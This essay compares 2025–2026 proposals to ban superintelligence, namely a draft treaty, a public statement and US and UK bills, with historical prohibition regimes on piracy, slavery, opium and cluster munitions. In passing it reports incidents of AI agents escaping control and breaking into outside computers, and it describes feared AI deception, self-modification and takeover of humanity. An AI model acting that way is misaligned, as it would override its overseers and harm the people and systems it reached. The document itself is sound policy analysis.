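# Global prohibition regimes and a ban on developing superintelligence

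## What a global prohibition regime is and what a superintelligence ban would forbid

A global prohibition regime is a set of international rules and national criminal laws that forbid states and private persons nearly everywhere from engaging in an activity. Such regimes are uncommon. Governments let one another decide whether to outlaw most activities. Selling alcohol, for example, is a crime in Kuwait and legal in Belgium, and neither country expects the other to change its law. No government claims the same freedom to permit piracy. In *Global prohibition regimes* (1990), the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann asked how norms against a few activities spread until nearly every state had outlawed them, and why some of the bans worked better than others. His examples included piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals.

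Since October 2025, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed adding the development of superintelligence to that list. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The main proposals are a public statement, a draft treaty and two national bills, one in the US Congress and one in the UK Parliament. None is in force. The older prohibitions provide the closest evidence of how such a ban might work, though the comparison is inexact in places.

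### Norms, regimes and prohibitions

A norm is a shared expectation about how a given kind of actor should behave, such as the expectation that police will not arrest a foreign ambassador. A regime is the body of norms, rules and procedures that governs one area of international life, often with an organisation to run it. Civil aviation and whaling each have one. A prohibition regime is a regime whose central norm is that nobody may engage in a particular activity at all.

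The norms that Nadelmann studied are part of both international law and states' domestic criminal law, and they apply to governments and private actors alike. Burglary is a crime in every country, but no treaty regime covers it because each state can deal with its own burglars. A treaty that governments sign without punishing anyone at home lacks the domestic part. Nadelmann found two main reasons for building a regime with both parts. One is practical, since the police of one state, or of two states working together, often cannot cope with crime that crosses many borders. The other is moral and emotional, and among its sources he lists religious belief, humanitarian sentiment, fear, prejudice and the urge to convert others.

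Arms control overlaps with prohibition, but it is usually a bargain between states about weapons that some of them already hold. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. It did not criminalize any act by private citizens, and neither side conceded that holding the weapons was wrong. The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to a prohibition regime because it bans a whole class of weapon and requires its members to make the banned acts crimes under their own laws.

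Ordinary regulation allows an activity under certain conditions. An airline, for example, may fly once an authority has certified its aircraft, and the authority's job is to make flying safe, not to reduce it. A prohibition forbids the activity by default, though it may leave exceptions, as the drug treaties do for morphine in hospitals.

### Frontier training, compute and superintelligence

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through an automated process called training. Computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from what the developers wanted, and adjust the weights slightly to shrink the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature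 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Because training produces a model's behaviour and no programmer specifies it, developers cannot reliably predict how the model will act in unfamiliar situations. Frontier AI training is the training of the most capable models of the day.

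All this adjusting is done by arithmetic, which is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP count measures the total work in a training run, not its speed. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that policy drafts commonly use as a yardstick, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> such operations a second. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would therefore take one chip about thirty years, or ten thousand chips a little more than a day. The largest runs use far more FLOP than that. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty gives an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4.

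Frontier training requires compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, and few companies can make the specialised chips that provide it. Most proposals therefore treat compute as the chokepoint. It is an imperfect one because researchers keep finding ways to get a more capable model from the same number of operations.

Superintelligence is harder to define than a FLOP count. Scher and colleagues use the word for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and "artificial general intelligence" for systems that perform at about the human level in every cognitive domain. They expect general intelligence to come first. They mainly fear that AI able to do AI research would then improve itself quickly, within months or a few years, and that a system with goals its makers did not intend would permanently disempower humanity. They concede that bans are not usually the best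 way to handle a dangerous technology, but think this one is an exception because a mistake could not be undone.

Piracy existed before anyone outlawed it, and the slave trade was already a large business when campaigners turned against it. The draft treaty and both bills on superintelligence would ban something that does not yet exist. Their proponents argue that a law punishing only the finished system would come too late, so the drafts also restrict steps that might lead to it. These steps make up much of what the drafts would forbid in practice.

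### The statement and the draft treaty

The shortest proposal is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published in October 2025. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. According to Scher and colleagues, scientists must broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and the public must strongly support developing it. The statement is not binding, and it does not specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

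The MIRI draft agreement, published the following month, attempts to turn that demand into a treaty. Its signatories, beginning with the United States and China, would undertake not to develop or deploy superintelligence and not to let anyone within their jurisdiction do so. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be unlawful, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Signatories would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, track chip production, and restrict research that could advance AI towards superintelligence or defeat the monitoring. A technical body would run inspections under an Executive Council, which would at first consist of only the United States and China and act by unanimous consent. Existing AI systems and narrow applications such as medical diagnosis could stay in use. The treaty could not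 bind a state that stayed outside, but it would authorise members to act against any state or group trying to build superintelligence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with targeted cyber or military attacks.

The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. Although the draft's aim is prohibition, nearly all its mechanisms come from arms control. MIRI cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the model for the opening article, START I for gathering and inspecting equipment, and the Chemical Weapons Convention for short-notice inspections. The draft leaves each member to write its own criminal law.

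It remains a private proposal. Its drafters acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist, that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that inspections would put sensitive information at risk. A year ago they judged that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it.

### The American bill

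Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives a definition with two alternative parts. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Under the first part, the ban would cover a system that only equalled people over a broad range, which is closer to what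 Scher and colleagues mean by general intelligence. Press reports, however, described the target as AI that exceeds human ability.

No "person or entity" could develop or deploy such a system. An individual who broke the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also ban some AI short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that it covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

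The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, but its pause on developing advanced AI would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. After that, companies would submit plans to the department before development and would need its approval before release. The department would also monitor frontier systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. It would work with the State Department towards international agreements, and the bill would make it US policy to use tools such as export controls to prevent development anywhere in the world.

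To support the bill, its sponsors pointed to recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI systems had escaped control and broken into other companies' computers (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The week the bill was launched, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win outright. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a deal with China on AI, praised the sponsors but withheld its endorsement, preferring what its chief executive called a more measured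 approach.

The bill has not become law. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the UK text with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and Alex Sobel, a backbench MP from the governing Labour party, introduced it on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the text as a first step toward an international agreement.

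ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. Developing a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly would be an offence, and so would deploying or operating one. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could face a penalty of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Courts would nearly always order the model and its weights to be destroyed. Neither good intentions nor a company's voluntary safety code would be a defence to deliberate development.

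The draft sorts the steps towards superintelligence under three headings:

- "Precursor resources" are measurable inputs. Ministers would have to list compute as one, and the large suppliers they designated would have to record who used it, how much and, so far as they knew, for what.
- "Precursor skills" are abilities such as breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies, where the AI does these things without meaningful human direction.
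- "Precursor accelerants" are research goals that would bring superintelligence closer. The one that the draft names is AI research carried out largely by AI, and pursuing it intentionally would carry the same penalties as building the superintelligence itself.

These provisions would cover a good deal of current AI work. On a plain reading, a British laboratory that set out to make a model markedly better at breaking into computer systems without human help would commit the main offence, even if the model came nowhere near threatening the state. Automated research would also be a crime if the AI shaped the goals or methods and no person had approved them in advance at each material stage.

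The offences in the British draft would apply to private persons, companies and the Crown, so a ministry or an intelligence agency could not run an exempt project. Sanders and Casar's summary contains no equivalent provision for the US government. The British draft has a narrower geographic scope, since work done wholly outside the United Kingdom would not be an offence. To close that gap, it would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban, convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting in each half of the year, and report annually to Parliament on progress. The draft has no clause for lifting the ban, which would last until a later Parliament repealed it.

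The government declined to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government did not consider the bill the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

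The bill was due for its second reading, the debate on its general principles, on 13 November. It has not become law, and according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, bills from individual members very rarely pass because they lack time and government support. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake secured a separate backbench debate for 19 November, the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Such debates can put pressure on ministers but do not change the law. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported beforehand that Lake would call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for British leadership of an international effort.

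### Two questions for the historical comparison

MIRI's treaty text supplies international rules and leaves the crimes to national law. The two bills would create crimes and direct their governments to seek a treaty. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an agreement abroad. A prohibition regime needs both international rules and national crimes, and the first question the older cases can help answer is whether enough states, including the United States and China, would ever adopt both.

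The other question is whether a ban, once formed, could make the banned activity rare. A prohibition can remain law without doing so. Nearly every state outlaws drug trafficking, yet it continues. Nadelmann argued that success depends not only on states' commitment and resources, but also on how vulnerable the activity is to the measures governments can take against it. For superintelligence, even rarity might not be enough. The world can tolerate a little piracy, but MIRI expects that a single superhuman AI, built anywhere by present methods, would most likely end in catastrophe.

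## The five stages of a prohibition regime and where frontier AI stands

Piracy, slavery and drug trafficking became crimes almost everywhere by a similar route, which Nadelmann divided into "four or five stages". The count is loose because some prohibitions never reach the last one. A set of reading notes on his article, *Nadelman* (2008), quotes the sequence at length:

1. Most societies regard the activity as legitimate, at least under certain conditions and for certain groups of people. States often take a leading part in it.
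2. Legal scholars, religious groups and other moral entrepreneurs (people who work to have an accepted activity seen as wrong and outlawed) redefine it as a problem and an evil. Open government involvement gradually becomes harder to defend.
3. Supporters of a ban campaign for all states to suppress the activity and make it a crime, and for international conventions to that end.
4. Much of the world passes criminal laws and enforces them, while conventions and international institutions coordinate the work.
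5. In some cases the activity becomes much rarer and survives "only on a small scale and in obscure locations".

Campaigners, who often have nothing to gain themselves, persuade people to see an accepted activity as suspect. To take their campaign abroad, they usually need the support of a government with influence over other governments. *Banning Evil* (Garcia, 2012), a study of the ban on cluster munitions, lists the means such campaigns have used, from diplomatic pressure to military intervention. Criminal laws then spread most readily when the strongest states already have them. Nadelmann observed that the norms that went global mostly mirrored those states' laws. He and Peter Andreas later wrote, in a book quoted in *Banning Evil*, that moral agreement was not enough. Whether the activity then becomes rare depends mainly on how well policing works against it, and new technology can change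 that.

### Piracy, the slave trade and opium

In the sixteenth century, European rulers profited from piracy when it hurt their rivals. Elizabeth I of England took a share of the plunder from Francis Drake's raids on Spanish ships and ports, and knighted him in 1581. Governments also issued letters of marque, which licensed private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels in wartime and keep most of the proceeds. Captains who held these letters were called privateers, while those who made the same attacks without one could be hanged as pirates.

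Governments turned against sea robbery as their own trade grew and raiders began to cost them more than they brought in. When peace in 1713 left thousands of sailors without work, many became pirates, and Britain responded with warships, pardons and mass hangings. By the late 1720s piracy in the Atlantic was rare. The corsairs of North Africa, who sailed with their rulers' backing, lasted until France took Algiers in 1830. In the 1856 Declaration of Paris, the powers that had just fought the Crimean War declared privateering abolished, and most other maritime states joined them. The United States refused because it had a small navy and counted on privateers, but it has not licensed any in a war since. No general treaty defined piracy until 1958, long after the great pirate fleets had gone.

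States were just as deeply involved in the slave trade. The English crown chartered the Royal African Company in 1672, and the king's brother led it. In 1713 Britain won the contract to supply enslaved Africans to Spain's American colonies. Quakers in Pennsylvania protested against slavery as early as 1688. Organised campaigning in Britain began in 1787, when twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to abolish the trade. Denmark had banned its own trade by 1803, and Britain and the United States passed their bans in 1807.

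Britain pressed other countries to follow. At the Congress of Vienna in 1815 it got the European powers to condemn the trade, though they set no date for ending it. It paid Spain £400,000 for a treaty in 1817, and kept a naval squadron off West Africa for decades. In 1850 its warships seized slavers inside Brazilian harbours, and Brazil closed its ports to the trade. The last known slave voyages across the Atlantic took place in the 1860s. The main multilateral treaties, the Brussels Act of 1890 and the Slavery Convention of 1926, came after that and dealt with the slavery and slave trading that remained elsewhere.

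The opium trade began with even more open state backing. The British East India Company held a monopoly on Bengal opium, which private traders smuggled into China. Britain fought two wars with China, in 1839–42 and 1856–60, in which the trade was a central issue, and China legalised imports during the second. Missionaries and Quakers campaigned against the trade for decades, and in 1906 the House of Commons resolved that it was "morally indefensible". The United States, which had acquired the Philippines and their opium problem in 1898, led the diplomatic push for international controls. Thirteen states met at Shanghai in 1909 and passed non-binding resolutions. The Hague convention of 1912 was the first drug treaty with binding duties, and the peace treaties after the First World War brought many more states into it. The Single Convention of 1961, which almost every state has joined, replaced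 most of the earlier agreements. It limits the listed drugs to medical and scientific use and requires its members to punish unauthorised production and trade.

Drug prohibition followed Nadelmann's order most closely, with a moral campaign, a conference, a convention and then criminal laws nearly everywhere, but the drug trade never became rare. Atlantic piracy and the Atlantic slave trade had largely disappeared before there were general treaties on them. In both cases, a strong navy did much of what conventions do in Nadelmann's model.

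### Cluster munitions

Denise Garcia, a political scientist, applied the stages to a much newer ban, the one on cluster munitions. A cluster munition is a container that opens in the air and scatters up to several hundred bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Before 2008 no treaty specifically restricted making, selling or using cluster munitions, and according to *Banning Evil* they made up 80 per cent of American artillery ammunition.

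Belgium passed the first national ban on cluster munitions early in 2006. That summer, during a war of about a month, Israel fired as many as four million submunitions into Lebanon, and up to a million did not explode. Garcia treats this as the shock that led to the treaty. In November, members of the existing convention on inhumane weapons failed to agree on a mandate for negotiations, and Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, invited willing states to meet in Oslo instead. Forty-six states attended in February 2007. A coalition of about 200 organisations, together with the Red Cross, kept the talks focused on injuries to civilians rather than the weapons' military usefulness. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which entered into force in August 2010.

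The early stages fit this history well, but Garcia thought the model only partly useful because Nadelmann's regimes rest on criminal law and she saw little of it here. (The convention does require its members to impose penal sanctions.) The larger problem was that major producers and holders stayed out. Garcia lists China, Russia, the United States, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil. She still predicted that no country with moral ambitions was likely to use the weapons again, but that has not held up. Syria's government used them from 2012, and Russia and Ukraine have both used them since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine some from its own stocks in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025. The treaty did change the conduct of some states, including Britain, which had used the weapons frequently. But a coalition of willing states could write it quickly partly because the biggest producers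 did not take part.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink offer a simpler sequence in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which covers norms of all kinds, not only those against crimes. A norm emerges when norm entrepreneurs persuade a first group of states. After a tipping point it cascades, as other governments adopt it to protect their international standing, even without much pressure at home. Finally, people internalize the norm and stop arguing about it. This last stage concerns belief, whereas Nadelmann's concerns how much of the activity is left. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, but add that the adopters must include the states whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose. The cluster munitions ban easily met the first condition but not the second. For a ban on superintelligence, the indispensable states are the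 United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

### Frontier AI as an accepted activity

Frontier training is lawful, and governments spend public money to get more of it. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a British technology minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the government was investing over £500 million through a sovereign AI unit, had announced five "growth zones" to speed up data centres and was expanding public computing. She argued that leading in AI development would itself keep Britain safest (debate republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026). Even in a September statement about AI agents that had exceeded their instructions, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain should be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

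This resembles the period of letters of marque more than the period of abolition. But Elizabeth I knew about Drake's raids and wanted them, whereas most governments that fund AI say they want medicines, growth and better public services, and few say they want superintelligence. President Trump, who has talked of winning the race to superintelligence, is the clearest exception among national leaders.

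### Warnings from laboratories and ministers

The case that opinion has begun to turn is fairly strong. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk "to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Two days earlier, a UN-backed scientific panel had warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

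British ministers also changed their language over the year. In January, the reply to a Lords question left open whether superintelligence was achievable (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 3 February, the government whip Lord Leong said that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament). By October, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) described the country as crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence".

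The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November. He read a committee of MPs a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, said it believed, though with much uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham was particularly worried about AI that builds better AI without human involvement, and he told the committee that the laboratories themselves had said intervention was needed. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript.

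These warnings are about danger, however, whereas in Nadelmann's account campaigners persuade people that the activity is evil. Hardly any of the speakers at the UN or in the British government called frontier development wrong. Burnham told the MPs that AI would bring huge gains within a decade. The other half of the redefinition, in which government involvement becomes embarrassing, has not happened either.

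Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman are also unusual messengers because they still run companies that build the systems they warn about. John Newton had captained slave ships, but he had left the sea more than thirty years before he gave evidence against the slave trade in 1788. Amodei and Altman's warnings carry weight because they know the technology, but the warnings also make it easier for listeners to conclude that the proper remedy is to supervise their companies, which is roughly what the companies have asked for.

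### The campaign in Parliament

Lawmakers in several countries have asked for tighter control of AI, and the campaign for an outright ban is most visible in Britain. A peer told the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, that the government should recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium.

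Ten members gave speeches before the minister replied, and they divided about evenly. Hunt, Lord Strasburger, Baroness Foster, Lord Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Hereford favoured an international halt or something close to it. Of the other five, only Lord Stevenson objected to stopping the research as such, on the ground that inquiry and discovery are part of human nature. The rest mainly doubted that a halt would work:

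- Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, since the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was president and might obstruct others.
- Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, concluded that nobody could enforce one.
- Lord Patel also thought moratoriums would not work, and preferred measured regulation alongside other countries.
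- Lord Markham compared AI with nuclear weapons, which need huge and visible facilities and have spread anyway. He believed superintelligence would be easier to hide, and that a one-sided halt would leave the field to North Korea or al-Qaeda.

Eighteenth-century opponents of abolition made an argument much like Markham's, that France would take over any slave trade Britain gave up. The argument was serious, and Britain spent the following decades trying to prevent that outcome, which took a government willing to pay for the effort. Lloyd made no such commitment in January. She neither accepted nor expressly rejected a moratorium, and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and that she could not speculate about legislation.

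Support has grown since then. Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, says he is one of more than 125 parliamentarians who regard superintelligence as a national and global security threat and support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. That number overstates support for a ban, because someone can want binding rules without wanting a prohibition. The September letter asking Burnham to back the bill had just over 70 signatures. Stan reported that the signatories came from several parties and included Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

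The British government's position has moved, but not to prohibition. On 11 September a peer asked the Foreign Office what it was discussing with other governments about the dangers of superintelligence. The answer of 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described shared testing and information exchange and mentioned no treaty. Burnham's more ambitious November plan, in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), sets out four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He wants the G20 to agree on them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency next year. The principle that humans must always stay in control could support a ban on systems nobody can control, but as written it lets companies keep building while they try to satisfy it.

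Canadian politics has produced less that is relevant to a ban. Foster told the Lords that a declaration made through the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, whose members include Canadian and British legislators, called for a common regulatory framework for AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed both of the main international statements of the autumn, but neither proposes a ban.

In the United States, Senator Sanders wants the issue raised in election campaigns. When he and Casar unveiled their bill, he said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

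### Leaders at the UN, and the two indispensable states

The first of those statements appeared on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The first listed is Støre, now Norway's prime minister, who convened the Oslo talks on cluster munitions. The signatories called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also proposed that UN members explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

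That last idea is the closest a large group of governments has come to proposing a way to enforce a ban. An institution that can verify thresholds could one day enforce a ban on crossing one. But the leaders did not propose any prohibition, and the list published that day included no American, Chinese, British or French names.

The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Assembly for "responsible pacing" of AI. Even the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2025 statement calling for a ban, made narrower immediate demands that week. Its president, Aguirre, asked every country for licensing, legal liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself.

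France did sign the second statement, which came out of a meeting in Paris on 9 November. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, and to publishing non-sensitive evaluation results. Their stated aim was advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Governments at a comparable meeting on opium or the slave trade would not have invited the traders to co-sign a promise of wider access to what they sold.

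The US administration opposes international control, as Trump made clear in his General Assembly speech. Earlier in September he had played down fears about AI and stressed the American lead over China. He may accept some limits, since Burnham attributed the word "guardrails" to him when presenting the British plan, but the word doesn't suggest support for a ban.

China's position is harder to read. The evidence is thin and comes from *AI Bill* (2026), published in Stanisland Magazine, a British culture publication. *AI Bill* quotes President Xi Jinping as saying that AI will "always remain under human control". It also quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who responded to an essay by Amodei by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Guo was objecting to both the alarm and the rivalry, so Beijing might welcome talks on AI governance. But agreeing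 that the technology is an evil to be outlawed would go well beyond that.

Frontier training is still an accepted activity with strong state support. The development of superintelligence is partway through redefinition, mainly in Western countries, and an organised campaign against it has begun before the redefinition is complete. The campaign includes legislators and has a draft treaty, but no government leads it as Britain led the campaign against the slave trade or Norway the one against cluster munitions. No criminal law or convention against superintelligence is in force.

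### Campaigns that stalled

None of this shows how likely the campaign is to succeed. Nadelmann started from existing prohibitions and traced their origins. Anyone who does that will find moral entrepreneurs at the beginning, but a historian of failed campaigns would find them too. His cases do include weak regimes, such as the one against prostitution, which remains legal in many countries. But estimating a success rate would require a list of all the campaigns, including the forgotten ones.

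Alcohol is the best-known failure. By the early twentieth century, the temperance movement had redefined drinking as a social evil in much of the Protestant world. Russia, Iceland, Finland and the United States introduced prohibition between 1914 and 1920, and Norway banned spirits. In 1919, American campaigners helped found a World League Against Alcoholism to spread prohibition worldwide, and colonial powers signed a treaty restricting the liquor trade in much of Africa. An observer at the time using Nadelmann's stages could reasonably have placed alcohol further along than superintelligence is today.

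Wine-producing countries had no wish to adopt alcohol prohibition, and some pushed back. Spain threatened to stop buying Icelandic fish, and Iceland readmitted Spanish wine in 1922. Finland repealed its ban in 1932 and the United States in 1933. Prohibition failed to spread further even though it had won over the United States, one of the world's strongest states. The campaign against superintelligence has not won over any state that powerful.

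Another failed attempt, to put atomic weapons under international control, is closer in subject to a ban on superintelligence. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic activity, after which the United States would give up its own bombs. No other state had a bomb yet, and scientists who had built the American one were among the strongest advocates of international control. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and would not accept the proposed inspections and penalties. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Expert alarm and an early start were not enough to produce an agreement when the two most important states distrusted each other.

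### A practice that does not exist yet

The campaigners Nadelmann studied opposed existing practices. The London abolitionists could print a diagram of a loaded slave ship and publish survivors' testimony, and the Oslo negotiators could cite the harm cluster munitions had done in Lebanon. Superintelligence has no victims, so its opponents have to argue from forecasts and the behavior of weaker systems. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computers, have partly substituted for evidence of direct harm. Both Narayan's September statement and the leaders' call referred to such incidents. The incidents showed that developers can lose control of an AI system for a while, but not that a more capable one would be catastrophic, which is what supporters of a ban need to show.

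No industry yet depends on superintelligence as Liverpool merchants depended on the slave trade, which also removes an obstacle to a ban. However, a very large industry does depend on frontier training and hopes to build superintelligence. States have sometimes found it easier to renounce what they do not have. In 1995, they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle.

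Hunt gave the Lords a British example that he took from Baroness Harding. In the 1980s Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research proposed that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At the time, he said, they could keep one alive for only two. A 14-day limit is easier to specify than a ban on superintelligence, because the drafts of a ban now in circulation define superintelligence differently.

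## Self-protection and moral conviction as reasons for a ban

Most campaigners against superintelligence argue that it could destroy everyone, including the country that built it. The London abolitionists argued that the slave trade was wrong, even though Britain profited from it. This difference affects how a ban spreads, because a state that fears an activity has its own reason to give it up, while one that profits from it has to be persuaded, paid or forced.

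Nadelmann's two reasons for building a prohibition regime, one practical and one moral, correspond only loosely to this difference. The practical reason applies when, for example, a forger prints francs in Budapest. French police cannot raid the press, and if France makes a treaty with Hungary, the forger can move to Vienna. The moral reason can apply even when a state has suffered no damage.

A regime can have both reasons. Britain objected to the slave trade on moral grounds, but it also faced the border problem, because slavers escaped its search treaties by switching to the flag of a country that had not signed one. Bans are therefore clearer to classify by what the states behind them stood to gain. States adopt a self-protective prohibition because the activity harms them, and a moral prohibition because they believe the activity is wrong, even when they profit from it.

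### Motives in the older bans

Piracy is the clearest case of a ban adopted for self-protection. *Piracy and International Law*, published by the Israeli policy institute JCFA, points out that pirates attack ships of any nationality and that their attacks raise insurance and commodity prices for everyone. A single ship may belong to owners in one country, fly the flag of a second and carry cargo for five more. But the rulers who had once sponsored such attacks came to share an interest in stopping them only when the harm became widespread.

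Counterfeiting is similar. After police uncovered a Hungarian plot to forge French francs in 1925, France pressed for an international convention. The resulting treaty of 1929 required its members to punish forgery of foreign money as they punished forgery of their own. Every state that issues money gains from this rule in peacetime, but in wartime a state may gain more by breaking it, as Germany tried to do when it forged British banknotes in the Second World War.

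The American campaign against privateering had mixed motives. Michael J. Crawford shows that Benjamin Franklin combined humanitarian objections with a belief in free trade and sympathy for ruined merchants. American delegates still combined such arguments at the Hague Peace Conference of 1907, where they failed to get privateering and the capture of merchant ships abolished together.

Opium had killed and impoverished people in the countries that sought controls. Missionaries also thought the trade sinful, and the United States hoped that opposing it would win favour in China. *The global drug prohibition regime* attributes the modern system to political decisions by a group of powerful states. That helps explain why the drug treaties cover coca and cannabis but not alcohol and tobacco, which those states consumed and sold in large quantities.

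The reasons for restricting whaling shifted over time from self-protection toward moral conviction. In 1946, the whaling nations signed a convention to preserve whales so that the industry could keep hunting them. By 1982, when the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, many of its members hunted no whales, and a growing number of people believed that killing them was wrong. The legal essay *Whales* went further and argued that whales were acquiring an entitlement to life under international custom.

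### Why Britain turned against the slave trade

The ban on the slave trade is the standard example of a moral prohibition. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and Parliament banned the trade while Britain's share was still rising. Nadelmann thought such campaigns drew their power from "cosmopolitan" morality, the view that people have obligations to one another regardless of nationality. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), disagreed. They accepted that Britain had acted against its material interests, at great cost, but found that the abolitionists' strongest motives concerned England itself.

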